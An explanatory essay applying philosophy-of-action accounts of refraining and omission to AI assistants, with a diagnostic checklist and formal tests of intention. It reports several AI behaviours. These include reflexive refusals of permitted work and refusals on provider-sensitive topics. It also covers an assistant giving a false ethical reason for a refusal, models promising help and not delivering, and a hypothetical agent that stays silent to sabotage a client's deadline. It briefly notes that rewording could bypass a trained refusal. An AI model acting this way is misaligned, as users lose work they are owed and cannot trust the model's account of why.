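# Intentional refraining and mere non-performance in AI systems

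## What is the difference between refraining and simply not doing something?

Refraining is intentionally not doing something that one could have done. Philosophers of action distinguish it from forgetting, failing to notice, and not doing something because the question never comes up. They drew this distinction for human beings, but it is now also useful for AI systems, because assistants built on language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) carry out long tasks for users and sometimes leave part of a task undone.

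Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to tidy a shared folder and provides a page of instructions, including one to delete last year's customer records. The assistant is able to delete them. When it finishes, the folder is tidy but the records are still there, and its closing message lists the completed work without mentioning them. There are four possible explanations. The assistant may have considered the deletion, noted that an auditor might still need the records, and decided not to go ahead. It may have refused by reflex, because training had taught it to turn down requests to destroy customer data and the wording of the instruction was enough to trigger a refusal, whether or not there was an audit. It may have read the instruction at the start and lost track of it some forty steps later. Or it may never have received the instruction, because the software around the model cut the page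 off a few lines too early.

The folder and the closing message look the same in every case. An open refusal would have narrowed down the possible explanations, though often not by much. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 23% of the responses that left the task undone included no reason. They also note that a model may silently reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one, so the user sees an answer and no refusal.

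### Three everyday cases

Most of the vocabulary for sorting these histories comes from three cases that the philosopher Randolph Clarke discusses in *Negative Agency*. In the first, a woman decides not to take a chocolate from an open box and leaves her arms hanging at her sides. She is refraining, because she knows she could take one and her intention not to is the reason she doesn't. Philosophers dispute the exact conditions for refraining, but they agree that the clear cases have these features.

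Someone who thinks about an action and then doesn't do it has not necessarily refrained from it. Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, describes a man in a rocking chair on his porch who sees a car crash in the street, debates whether to help, and stays where he is because he does not want to disturb himself. He intentionally leaves the victims unaided. If he had been too nervous to make up his mind, he would have given the victims as much thought and they would have fared no better, but his failure to help would not have been intentional. Similarly, if an assistant's notes to itself discuss the customer records, that does not establish that the assistant decided to keep them.

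In Clarke's second case, he means to stop for milk on the way home, but his mind wanders (to the subject of omissions, in *Absence of action* (2012)) and he drives past the shop. His not buying milk is an omission because an omission is not doing something that one ought to do, meant to do, or was expected by others to do. It is unwitting because he is unaware of it at the time. It is also a lapse, since he had the errand in mind and then lost track of it. Not every unwitting omission is a lapse: a person who ought to send a thank-you note may never think of it at all. The assistant with the cut-off page is in a similar position. It had no internal representation of the deletion, which may be called a representational gap, but leaving the deletion undone is still an omission because the user had asked for it and was counting on it.

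The third case is a mime who stands frozen on a pavement for many minutes. Her refraining from moving takes effort, self-monitoring and constant small corrections of muscle tension, and Clarke thinks it is her act of holding the pose, described by what it is not. The refraining and the act happen at the same time and place, have the same causes and effects, and are equally difficult. In the chocolate case, no act of holding back need occur, because gravity keeps the woman's arms down just as it keeps the chocolates in the box. Michael Smith, a philosopher who counts keeping still as a bodily movement in a broad sense, says she nevertheless controls her body, since she makes sure her arm does not go towards the box. Clarke answers that the chocolates are under her control too, as she could move them whenever she liked, and nobody would say she is busy keeping them where they are.

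In *Omissions*, a review of Clarke's 2014 book of the same name, Nelkin and Rickless find it unsatisfying that some omissions would be acts and others nothing at all. They suggest that the wish for a unified theory pushes towards treating all omissions as absences. Whether some or all omissions are absences, someone who searches an AI system for the event that constitutes its refraining may not find one. The difference between refraining and forgetting would then have to lie in how the task came to be left undone.

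### What makes a missing action an omission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* notes that at any given moment a person is not doing a great many things, such as competing in the Olympics, writing poetry, or swimming the English Channel. It would be odd to accuse someone of omitting these things or to credit them with refraining. They are mere non-performances, things the person has not considered and that nothing calls for. *How Omissions Aren't Special* (Greasley, 2023), an article on criminal law, discusses the description of this category as "boundless" and mentions all the hardship a person fails to prevent merely by not sending more money to charity.

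A few of the many things an agent doesn't do stand out because something called for them. Clarke's account, as Nelkin and Rickless report it, requires a "norm, standard, or ideal" that the missing action would have met. In his case, the norm came from a promise to his wife to get the milk. His own plan would have been enough too, since he counts his earlier intention to stop at the shop among the things that make it true that he omitted to do so. A job can also call for an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a lecturer who oversleeps when the alarm fails omits to teach, but not intentionally. If the same lecturer stays away to protest salary cuts, the omission is intentional. For an AI assistant, a user's request or the developer's rules will usually call for the action.

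The boundary is not sharp. Clarke leaves open whether breaking a habit is enough for an omission, so it is unclear whether an assistant that has always ended its work with a summary, unasked, omits one on the day it doesn't. Zimmerman would drop the requirement of a norm. In his broadest sense of "omit", one omits anything one could have done but did not do. His example is Jones, who runs a mile every weekday and never at weekends. Nobody expects Jones to run on a Sunday and he has no duty to, but Zimmerman finds it correct, "though possibly pedantic", to say that he omits to. Zimmerman also doubts that anyone could spell out the norm, because it would have to cover the immoral, the illegal, the unexpected, the abnormal and so on. He prefers to say that some omissions are untoward and that people notice these.

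This disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides need some way to mark the not-doings that matter. The narrower use of "omission" usefully separates the question of whether anything called for the action from the question of whether the agent intentionally left it undone. Nobody had to take a chocolate, so the woman who passes one up refrains but omits nothing, as does someone who holds back a blow in a fit of anger. Clarke explicitly distinguishes omitting from refraining, although usage varies, and Nelkin and Rickless's summary of his book treats refrainings as the intentional kind of omission. The assistant that keeps the customer records for the auditor's sake both refrains and omits, because the user had told it to delete them. If it also considers writing to the auditor, unasked, and decides against it, it refrains without omitting anything.

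### Why it matters which one it was

Whether someone deserves credit for not doing something depends on whether they refrained from it. Clarke has not smoked for twenty years, and if he deserves praise for that, he deserves it for the whole period, including the nights he slept through and the many days he felt no temptation. A man who had never come across a cigarette would have the same record but deserve no praise. Blame is less straightforward. Zimmerman changes the story of the man on the porch so that his daughter has been kidnapped, he must stay near the telephone, and other people who could help have also seen the crash. He still intentionally leaves the victims unaided, but he may well do nothing wrong. A person can also think of feeding her friends' cat so that they can have a free weekend, know that she could, feel tempted, and still not do it. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in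 *Agency without Action*, use cases like this to ask which expectations can fairly limit the omissions people must answer for.

Forgetting is not always an excuse. Clarke proposes that a person who freely fails to do what she should is blameworthy if, in not realising this, she falls below a cognitive standard suited to her abilities and situation. He suggests at one point that her past record helps to set the standard. Nelkin and Rickless object that someone who has a good memory but has seldom used it would then face a standard so low that she could hardly fall short of it.

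The distinction also helps an investigator decide what sort of explanation to look for. The protesting lecturer was absent because of salary cuts, while the one who overslept was absent because an alarm clock didn't go off. Explanation is harder when the absence is itself supposed to explain something. In another of Clarke's cases, a patient dies because a doctor, out at dinner, never gave a life-saving injection. Nobody else gave the injection either, but people cite the doctor. Many philosophers respond that norms determine which absences count as causes. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, argues against two influential versions of this idea using cases of double prevention, in which one thing stops another that would have stopped the outcome. So it is safer to say that a norm makes an omission worth asking about than that it gives the omission causal powers.

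For people who build or use AI systems, the main practical use of this distinction is in choosing a fix. A note on the dashboard would have got the milk bought, but the woman who didn't eat the chocolate had forgotten nothing, so a note would not have changed what she did. Similarly, a reminder should help the assistant that lost track of the deletion but do little for the one that decided against it, which needs to be told that the audit is over. Fixing the cut-off page requires a change to the software. If a trained reflex is at fault, rewording the request might get round it once, but only further training would remove it. The assistant's own account can lead to a wrong diagnosis and wasted effort. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which examined conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes one in which the assistant refused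 to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The real obstacle was that it had no internet access, so arguing about ethics would not have helped the user.

### How a language model comes to do or not do something

Telling such histories apart requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains plainly. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. That token is added to the context and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible continuations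 twenty tokens long, and the model writes one of them. On Zimmerman's broad definition, it would be omitting every other continuation it could have written, which is a good reason to reserve the word "omitting" for cases where a request or a rule singles something out.

The model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from context to scores. A context of *m* tokens yields *m* rows of numbers, one for each position, and the last row determines the scores for the next token. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text for their own use, before the final answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on it.

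An assistant acts through tool calls, which are pieces of output that the surrounding software treats as commands, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund. The software carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model. When the customer records survive, the assistant has not made the tool call that would delete them. Hydari and Iqbal stress that small random differences between tokens can grow into different tool calls, so the same assistant with the same page of instructions might delete the records on Monday and leave them on Tuesday. They also distinguish the context from the system's wider state, which includes stored memory, files and the whole conversation. The software decides how much of that state goes into the context for a given call, so a line the user sent may not reach the model.

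Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model responds to requests, including which ones it refuses. It leaves the model with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. To an observer, a disposition to refuse can look like inability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that routinely produced one kind of analysis but declined to produce it on topics sensitive for its provider.

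Researchers have two main tools for looking inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the model's activations, such as whether a text is true. Steering changes the activations during a run to see what the change causes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the common form of steering, in which researchers record activations on two contrasting sets of texts, take the difference between the averages as a direction *d*, and replace an activation *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*, where *m* sets the strength of the change. Steering is the more demanding test because, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns, information that a probe can read may have no influence on what the model does. A successful probe for "the user wants these records deleted" would count against a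 representational gap, but it would not show whether that information played any part in the records' survival.

A refusal is a response that declines a request, whatever produced it. The model writes that response token by token, whereas refraining concerns the task that the response leaves undone. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or promise to help and do not, so Li and colleagues classified responses by whether they delivered the requested work.

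## What makes a person's not acting intentional?

Philosophers agree that the woman who passes up a chocolate refrains, but they disagree about what makes her inaction intentional and whether her intention has to cause anything. Most call refraining "intentional omission", even when nothing called for the action.

Awareness alone does not seem to make a person's not acting intentional. Zimmerman rejects O. H. Green's proposal that a person refrains from an action if she can perform it, does not perform it, and is aware of both facts. By that standard, the man on the porch would refrain from helping even if he was merely too nervous to make up his mind. Bonicalzi and De Caro use the word "witting" for the wider group of omissions that Green's proposal covers. The person who felt tempted to feed her friends' cat but did not do so omitted it wittingly, but that does not establish that she meant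 to leave the cat unfed.

Myles Brand required much more than awareness. On his account, a person refrains only if she does something else to stop herself from acting, like a policeman who holds his arm tensely at his side to keep from shooting a fleeing suspect. Some refraining is like this, but Zimmerman reports a counterexample from Douglas Walton. A man gives his wife the keys to the liquor cabinet to prevent himself from drinking. Two weeks later he tries to break it open for a glass of sherry, but fails. His precaution worked, yet he can hardly claim to have refrained from drinking.

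Brand's requirement also leaves out cases in which there is nothing to hold back. Clarke, in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, imagines seeing a freshly painted object with a sign telling people not to touch it. He has no uncertainty to settle, so he makes no decision. He comes to intend not to touch it, and he doesn't.

Intention is central to Zimmerman's own analysis. The man on the porch refrains from helping because four conditions hold: he could have gone to the victims or stayed in his chair, but not both; he believed this; he intended not to go; and he intentionally stayed where he was. The wet paint case counts against the last condition. Clarke refrains from touching the object while he stands looking at it, but he need not be doing anything he believes is incompatible with touching it.

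### Clarke's five conditions

In *Negative Agency*, Clarke manages without a second action. He offers five conditions that are together enough for a person to refrain from doing something at a particular time:

1. She has the ability and the opportunity to do it then.
2. She believes that she can.
3. Shortly before that time, and at that time, she intends not to do it.
4. Her intention prevents her from doing it, without undermining her control over whether she does.
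5. She is aware at the time that she is not doing it.

Clarke takes his understanding of prevention from the philosopher Phil Dowe. Coming to intend not to act prevents an action when it interferes with a process, such as deliberation, that would otherwise have led the person to act. For example, the woman may be talking herself into a chocolate when she remembers dinner and comes to intend not to have one. If forming that intention had set off an attack of narcolepsy, it would also have prevented her from taking a chocolate, but she would have lost control over whether she took one. She keeps control as long as she can still change her mind and reach for the box.

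More often, Clarke says, no such process is under way when people refrain. The intention may still inhibit action by weakening the motive to act, keeping the thought of acting from coming up, or turning attention elsewhere. He therefore presents the five conditions as sufficient and expects other sets to cover other cases.

He also separates refraining from deciding. Someone who decides not to eat a chocolate may change her mind a minute later and eat it, so deciding not to act is not the same as refraining. A person can also refrain without deciding. A walker who sees a snake on the path immediately intends not to take another step, and stops, without any doubt about what to do.

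The requirement of ability seems harder to defend when a person lacks an ability without knowing it. Zimmerman imagines that the man on the porch is fastened to his rocking chair without knowing it, and says that the man omits to try to go to the victims but does not omit to go. Nelkin and Rickless report two cases in which John notices a child in trouble in the water and chooses not to help, though he thinks a rescue would be easy. In one case, sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in. In the other, someone monitoring his thoughts would have made him decide against a rescue if he had seriously considered it. Clarke thinks that John intentionally leaves the child unsaved in the monitor case, but finds this unclear in the shark case. A person who is unable to act may therefore still intentionally not act, if the inability plays no part in what happens.

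### Sartorio's omission to intend

Carolina Sartorio argues that the intention not to act is the wrong thing to focus on. Shepherd, in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, quotes the case her argument is based on. In it, Sartorio could jump into a nearby pond and save a drowning child, but after thinking about it for a bit she chooses not to, and eats an ice cream.

Sartorio says that her not jumping in caused the child's death, and that her eating the ice cream did not. She applies the same reasoning to her intentions. She formed an intention not to jump in, and she also failed to form an intention to jump in, which she calls an omission to intend. She argues that the intention not to jump in is as irrelevant to her staying on the bank as the ice cream is to the death, and that she stayed there "because of what I omitted to intend to do".

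This argument matters for causalism, the view in the philosophy of action that an action is intentional because mental states such as intentions cause it in the right way. If refraining results from the lack of an intention, causalism is at best an incomplete theory of what people do intentionally.

Sartorio still has to explain what makes the resulting omission intentional, since a person who never noticed the child would also lack an intention to jump in. She answers that the agent's failure to form that intention was itself intentional. The agent voluntarily failed to form it, after deliberating about the reasons on both sides.

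Shepherd and Clarke both object that deliberating is not enough to make an omission intentional. When Shepherd watches basketball, he often wonders whether to get a beer from the fridge, and sometimes the game distracts him before he decides. He has formed no intention to get a beer, but he has not intentionally omitted to form one, because the question is still open for him. Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, makes the same point about a person who weighs the reasons and fails to make up her mind.

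They also object that Sartorio has moved the question back a step. She explains why an omission is intentional by appealing to a mental omission, and then needs to explain why that one is intentional. The word "voluntary" does not help her much. If it means "intentional", the explanation is circular. If it means that the agent was able to form the intention, it is too weak, because people unintentionally leave undone many things they are able to do. Appealing to a third omission would start a regress. Clarke asks why the first omission needs such an explanation if the mental one does not.

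In reply, Sartorio compares two people on the bank. One is unaware of a child in the water, so jumping in "didn't even cross her mind". The other, Diana, knows about the child and decides to go on eating her ice cream. Sartorio considers Diana's omission to intend to jump in intentional ("Surely, it is"). Shepherd finds this unhelpful because it repeats the original judgement, and because an option can cross a person's mind without her doing anything intentional about it.

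Sartorio's contrast is real, but the distracted basketball fan is an intermediate case between the two people she contrasts, because he thought of the option but made no decision about it. Diana did decide, and her decision left her with the intention that Sartorio set aside as irrelevant. Sartorio allows that some such intention may have to exist and denies only that it has to cause anything. The objection about distraction does not refute that narrower claim.

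Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, challenges the parallel that leads Sartorio to this claim. Sartorio treats Diana's intention not to jump in and her omission to intend to jump in as competing causes. Bacchini argues that they cannot compete, because the intention is the particular form that the omission takes. Similarly, someone who omits to go to New York next Monday has to do so in some particular way, such as by going to Rome or watching television all day in San Francisco. Going to Rome would then be a way of not going to New York, so the two do not compete.

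Bacchini's defense of causalism implies that anyone who goes jogging is also omitting to fly to New Delhi and to tile a bathroom floor. Bacchini accepts this counterintuitive result and explains that people mention only the omissions that matter psychologically, socially or morally.

### What the intention has to cause

Clarke's own causal requirement, from a 2010 article, is that the intention must cause some of what the person goes on to think and do. He does not require it to cause the omission itself, because he doubts that an absence can be an effect. For example, Ann intends not to pick up Bob at the airport, and this intention leads her to consider what to do instead, decide to play the piano, and then play it.

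He supports the requirement with two stories about Diana. In the ordinary one, she decides not to save the child, wonders what to do next, and walks over to get a better view of the drowning. In the other, a chip in her brain takes over just after she decides and causes everything she then thinks and does. Neuroscientists had implanted the chip earlier and happened to test it at that moment, knowing nothing of her decision. Because of an unforeseen flaw, the chip would have stayed inactive if she had instead decided to jump into the water, so she would have jumped in if she had chosen to.

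Clarke judges that Diana does not intentionally omit to save the child once the chip has taken over. Her behaviour matches her intention by "pure happenstance", because the intention does not influence anything that follows.

Sartorio agrees with the verdict but suggests three other explanations for it. The first is that Diana's omission to intend did not cause her omission to jump. Clarke replies that it made a difference, because the chip would have stayed inert if she had decided to jump in. The second is that her intention had to cause the omission itself. Clarke points out that intentions would then play an even larger role in refraining than he had claimed. The third is that Diana needed to intend, and carry out, some other action incompatible with jumping in. Clarke counters with the wet paint example, in which someone refrains without any such action. He grants that several explanations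 might be correct at once and that no single example may settle the matter.

Shepherd agrees that Diana's intention must play some role, but thinks Clarke has not identified it. Requiring only that the intention cause some later thought is too weak. Suppose Kevin normally wakes his wife from her nap at two o'clock. One day he forms an intention not to, and goes for a jog. When he gets back at half past two, she is awake and correctly accuses him of leaving her asleep on purpose. Kevin's intention may have caused him to think of jogging, but it could just as well have caused him to think of a beer in the refrigerator. Neither thought helps explain why his not waking her was intentional.

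Clarke's talk of happenstance suggests that the intention should make the match between what a person intends and what she does more than luck. Shepherd considers two ways it could do this. First, the intention might block competing plans, as when someone resolves not to eat a second piece of cake and then resists the idea of just one bite. But someone who is already full may have no competing plan to block. Second, the intention might help the person stay in control of what she does. But people remain in control when they drop one intention for another, so control does not guarantee that behaviour will match intention.

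Shepherd proposes instead that the intention must cause a disposition not to act, which it does by changing what the person believes and wants. Someone who intends not to do a thing usually comes to believe that she won't do it, makes other plans on that basis, and has some motivation to stick to them. For Kevin to have this disposition, his intention or the changes it caused must help explain why he doesn't wake his wife in at least some of the situations where he intends to let her sleep and the question of waking her comes up. For example, he might consider waking her and decide against it, or go out to avoid temptation.

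A person can have the disposition without acting on it every time. Kevin might see a good reason to wake his wife and do so, just as a fragile vase can survive a light tap. The person also does not have to be thinking about the matter at the time. Kevin was out jogging at two o'clock and may not have thought about his wife, but he was disposed to leave her asleep because he had intended to.

The disposition also has to come about in a suitable way. Shepherd imagines a wizard who reads Kevin's intention and resolves to stop him if he ever tries to wake his wife. Some philosophers would say that Kevin is now disposed not to wake her, but this disposition doesn't come from his own beliefs and motives. A similar difficulty arises when a person would never have done the thing anyway. She may already be disposed not to do it, so her intention has to add something to that disposition.

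What the person intends also matters. Jim leaves the milk at the store to annoy his spouse, but she has already bought some and is pleased. He does not please her intentionally, because pleasing her was not part of what he intended.

Shepherd says his condition explains the chip case better than Clarke's does, but he gets this result by specifying that the chip stops Diana's intention from disposing her not to jump in. In Clarke's version of the case, she could have acquired that disposition in the moment before the chip took over. Shepherd is not convinced that she fails to refrain in that version. If she does fail, he says, a full account will need a further condition, perhaps that the agent stays in control. His proposal is therefore best understood as one necessary part of an account of refraining. It improves on Clarke's because it connects the intention to the particular thing left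 undone.

### Side effects, absent minds and long resolutions

In some cases, a person can intentionally not do something without even intending not to do it. Clarke imagines reaching a fork in a path and intentionally taking the shorter path on the left, aware that he is giving up the scenery on the right. He never formed an intention not to go right, yet he thinks it may be correct to say that he intentionally didn't. He therefore requires only an intention with "relevant content", and the intention to go left is relevant enough. Shepherd mentions another of Clarke's examples, in which a smoker, Charles, is unsure that he can last a week without a cigarette. If people cannot intend what they expect to fail at, Charles does not intend not to smoke. He can still intend to try not to, and if he succeeds, he has refrained.

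It is harder to say how far this allowance extends. In Shepherd's example, Jack promises to water someone's plants but goes skiing instead. He does not set out to neglect the plants, but he foresees that going skiing will prevent him from watering them. Shepherd says one can argue that this omission is intentional, but that the matter is controversial and his own condition may not cover it.

Jack's case resembles the fork, since both people intend one thing and know that it excludes another. Zimmerman would require each of them to have intended not to do the excluded thing. The man on the porch in his example may have thought of getting a drink of water as a third possibility, but he did not intentionally omit to get one unless he intended not to. One reason to count the omission at the fork as intentional, but not Jack's, is that the person at the fork is choosing between left and right,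 so picking one means rejecting the other. Jack was choosing whether to go skiing, and the dry plants were a drawback of going.

The philosopher Katarzyna Paprzycka gives norms a larger role in explaining intentional omission. Joshua Knobe showed in 2003 that people tend to call a side effect intentional when it is morally bad but not when it is morally good. Paprzycka's explanation is roughly that someone who knowingly allows a bad side effect is intentionally omitting to do what a norm requires, whereas someone who allows a good one has not failed to do anything required. On this account, Jack would count as intentionally leaving the plants dry because he knew he was breaking his promise. The account is less helpful with the chocolates, because the woman refrained from taking one even though no norm required her to take it.

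A person can also intentionally not do something without being aware of it at the time. Someone who decides not to attend a conference may make no travel arrangements and then be so busy that week that she never thinks of it. Clarke says that she can still be intentionally not attending. Zimmerman's analysis is convenient for describing such cases because it allows a person to intentionally omit, on one date, to do something on a later date. In *Reply to Sartorio*, Clarke goes further and describes a man who isn't conscious at all. Tom is out drinking with friends who vow to continue until morning, but he is tired and goes home. Clarke holds that Tom is intentionally not drinking with them when they toast the sunrise, even though he is asleep.

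Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, sets a stricter mental requirement. She argues that intentional omissions are continuing activities that people start, control and sustain, and that they always require procedural metacognition about the action not done. Procedural metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own mental processes while they are going on. This seems right for a person who is resisting a cigarette. But Tom is not monitoring anything at dawn, so his case counts against any version of the requirement that applies from moment to moment.

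Clarke's twenty years without smoking raise the same problem on a larger scale. He distinguishes episodic refraining, which lasts a fairly short time, from periodic refraining, which can last for years. At first his resolution may have had to inhibit him from smoking, but now it does little or nothing. He says he does not know what causal story, if any, explains this kind of refraining.

The disposition Shepherd describes largely explains how a person can intentionally not do something for years. A disposition can persist through sleep and through long periods when nothing triggers it, as a vase stays fragile in a locked cupboard. If Clarke's resolution not to smoke disposed him to turn down cigarettes, and would still help explain his turning one down tonight, then his not smoking has been intentional for the whole period. The case is less clear if the resolution has lapsed and he has merely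 lost the taste for tobacco. He would be just as unlikely to smoke, but a resolution he made twenty years ago would now be a distant cause of his not smoking, and calling his abstinence intentional would be harder to justify.

### Whether a refraining is an event

Long refrainings are hard to account for partly because there seems to be no particular event to explain. Michael Smith counts keeping still as a movement. He would identify even the woman's refraining from a chocolate with a movement, one that she knows how to make and that is caused by a desire and a belief of hers. Jonathan Payton identifies omissions in general with movements, but he does not claim that all these movements are actions.

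In *Absence of action*, Clarke objects that movements and omissions have different properties. Al forgets that he planned a stroll with Tom and accepts Sue's invitation to go jogging. His jogging may be fast, but his not walking with Tom isn't fast, and Sue's invitation may have caused the jogging without causing the omission. Clarke concludes that in many cases there is nothing that is the omission. Nelkin and Rickless point out that this makes some of his arguments awkward. For instance, he says that a child who holds still is doing something difficult, while her not leaping and shouting is not difficult at all. If her not leaping is nothing, it is hard to see how he can compare the two.

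Kärki's continuing activities are one intermediate position. Buckareff (2018) offers another in *I'm just sitting around doing nothing*, arguing that causalists should separate their theory of intentional agency in general from their theory of intentional action. He can then treat intentional omitting as a causal process that need not produce an action. Philosophers have not settled what kind of thing a refraining is, but the conditions above do not depend on the answer. Clarke designed his five conditions so that they could hold even if nothing in the world is the refraining, and Shepherd assumes that omissions are absences.

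### A checklist for AI systems

We can ask four questions from this debate about an AI system that does not do a task it could have done. The example is the assistant that tidied the folder and left last year's customer records in place.

1. Did the system represent the option? The assistant must at some point have represented deleting the records as something it could do. This is the least contested item, since even Sartorio excludes a person whose mind the action never crossed. The representation need not be active when the task goes undone, as the unattended conference illustrates. Having it is not enough, because the distracted basketball fan had it too.

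2. Did it intend not to act? Most of these philosophers require an intention of some kind, but it need not be an intention not to do the thing in question. Intending something that the system recognises as an alternative may be sufficient, as at the fork. Whether a foreseen side effect counts is in dispute, so an assistant that skipped the deletion only because it gave priority to other work would be a borderline case, like Jack. Whether a machine can have intentions at all is a separate question, for which researchers have proposed formal definitions.

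3. Did the intention play a causal role? This item is the most contested. Sartorio denies that the intention has to cause anything, Clarke requires it to affect later thought or conduct, and Shepherd requires it to produce a disposition not to act. Suppose that the assistant decides in its reasoning trace to keep the records, but the software removes that passage before the model chooses its next tool call, and the model moves on to something else. The records survive and the decision matches the outcome, but only by luck, as with Diana and the chip. On Shepherd's account, one would want to know what the assistant would have done if the question of the records had come up again.

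4. Was it aware of not acting? Awareness belongs to Clarke's set of sufficient conditions, but he does not think it strictly necessary at the time of the omission, and Tom refrains in his sleep. Kärki's requirement of metacognition is stricter. Awareness without an intention is too little in any case: an assistant could note in its closing message that the records were still there and never have settled whether to delete them.

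## Can an AI system intend not to do something?

Most accounts of refraining require an intention. Several researchers have defined intention functionally, without reference to consciousness, by what a system's choice depends on and how that choice would change in other circumstances. They mostly had actions in mind, but their definitions also cover a system that does nothing, provided doing nothing counts as one of its options.

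### Testing what an agent was trying to achieve

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask which outcomes gave an agent its reason for choosing one action over another. An agent that chose action *a* intended to cause an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause *o*. Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, though he knew the fire would destroy it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

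Another of their examples is a surgical robot that operates on a patient with a brain tumour. The patient will probably not survive the operation but has no chance without it. The robot operates, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery does not make withholding it more attractive. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended that, because it would have had no reason to operate on someone who was sure to survive without surgery.

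In this example, the robot acts and inaction is the alternative. The test can also compare them with inaction as the choice and action as the alternative. Doing nothing is then another option with a value, so the test does not depend on whether refraining is an event.

Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what it believed. Ward and colleagues borrow an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Likewise, an assistant that has no idea its silence will harm anyone cannot have intended the harm.

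### An agent that stays silent

Suppose a scheduling agent can either send a client a message or stay silent. The message would confirm next week's meeting and remind the client of a deadline they will otherwise miss. Sending it is worth 4 to the agent, where the number represents only how the agent ranks its options, not how it feels about them.

Two versions of this agent both stay silent. A sabotaging agent values the missed deadline at 10 and gets nothing else from staying silent. A cost-saving agent values silence at 6 because it saves the cost of a message, and values the missed deadline at 0. To find out whether each agent intended the client to miss the deadline, we guarantee that the client will miss it even if the message is sent.

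| | Staying silent | Sending | Sending, with the missed deadline guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging agent | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Cost-saving agent | 6 | 4 | 4 |

For the sabotaging agent, sending is now worth 14, which is more than staying silent. Its only reason for staying silent was to make the client miss the deadline, so it intended that outcome. For the cost-saving agent, sending is still worth only 4, so the missed deadline was a side effect. This agent intended to save the money, since guaranteeing the saving would raise the value of sending to 10.

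An agent can also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. If the missed deadline and the saving were worth 5 each, silence would be worth 10. Guaranteeing either one would raise the value of sending only to 9, but guaranteeing both would raise it to 14. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to pass the test together if no smaller part of it would pass. This condition excludes irrelevant outcomes, so someone who gives to charity for several reasons does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

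The cost-saving agent did not intend the client to miss the deadline, but it may still have intended to stay silent. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an intended action separately from an intended outcome. An intended action requires that the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much value from it as from any alternative. Silence meets these conditions for both agents. The outcome test shows what the silence was for but does not determine whether it was intentional.

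### Choosing the alternatives

Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended outcome, which also involves fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent would still prefer its original choice. The older definition adds that the intended outcome must be the best one the agent thinks its action could have. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommendation algorithm that gets a high reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet under the older definition it intends the user to keep watching only in this case. Their own definition counts only outcomes the agent believes it can affect. So if the scheduling agent knows that the client is in hospital and will miss the deadline whatever happens, it cannot stay silent in order to cause the miss.

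Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also introduced the reference set, the list of alternatives to compare with what the agent did. People often compare an action with doing nothing, which the two researchers consider a natural default. This default doesn't work when the agent did nothing, because an option cannot be an alternative to itself, so somebody has to decide which action the agent didn't take belongs on the list.

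Their example of the ruined shoes shows how much the choice of alternatives matters. An agent can rescue George, rescue both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10, the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1, and rescuing Tom and Jim would also ruin the agent's new shoes, which subtracts 10.5. Rescuing George is worth 9 and rescuing the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent rescues George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intended to save George but did not intend to protect the shoes. If we also compare it with rescuing Tom and Jim, the result changes. Guaranteeing clean shoes would raise the value of that rescue to 19, more than the 9 for rescuing George, so the agent also intended to protect the shoes when it left Tom and Jim unsaved.

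The same thing can happen with the sabotaging agent. Suppose the only alternative on the list is to update another client's calendar, which lowers the value by 1 and leaves the first client to miss the deadline. That option is worth 9 with or without the guarantee, and silence is worth 10, so the agent would not count as intending the miss. If the message is added to the list, the agent does count as intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the list should include what others expect or what morality requires, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

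### Side effects and legal duties

Criminal law can treat a side effect as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts legal categories of intent to software. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. It obliquely intends a result that it did not aim at but considered an almost certain side effect of something it did intend. The standard example is a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. The cost-saving agent likewise obliquely intended the missed deadline if it considered the client almost certain to forget.

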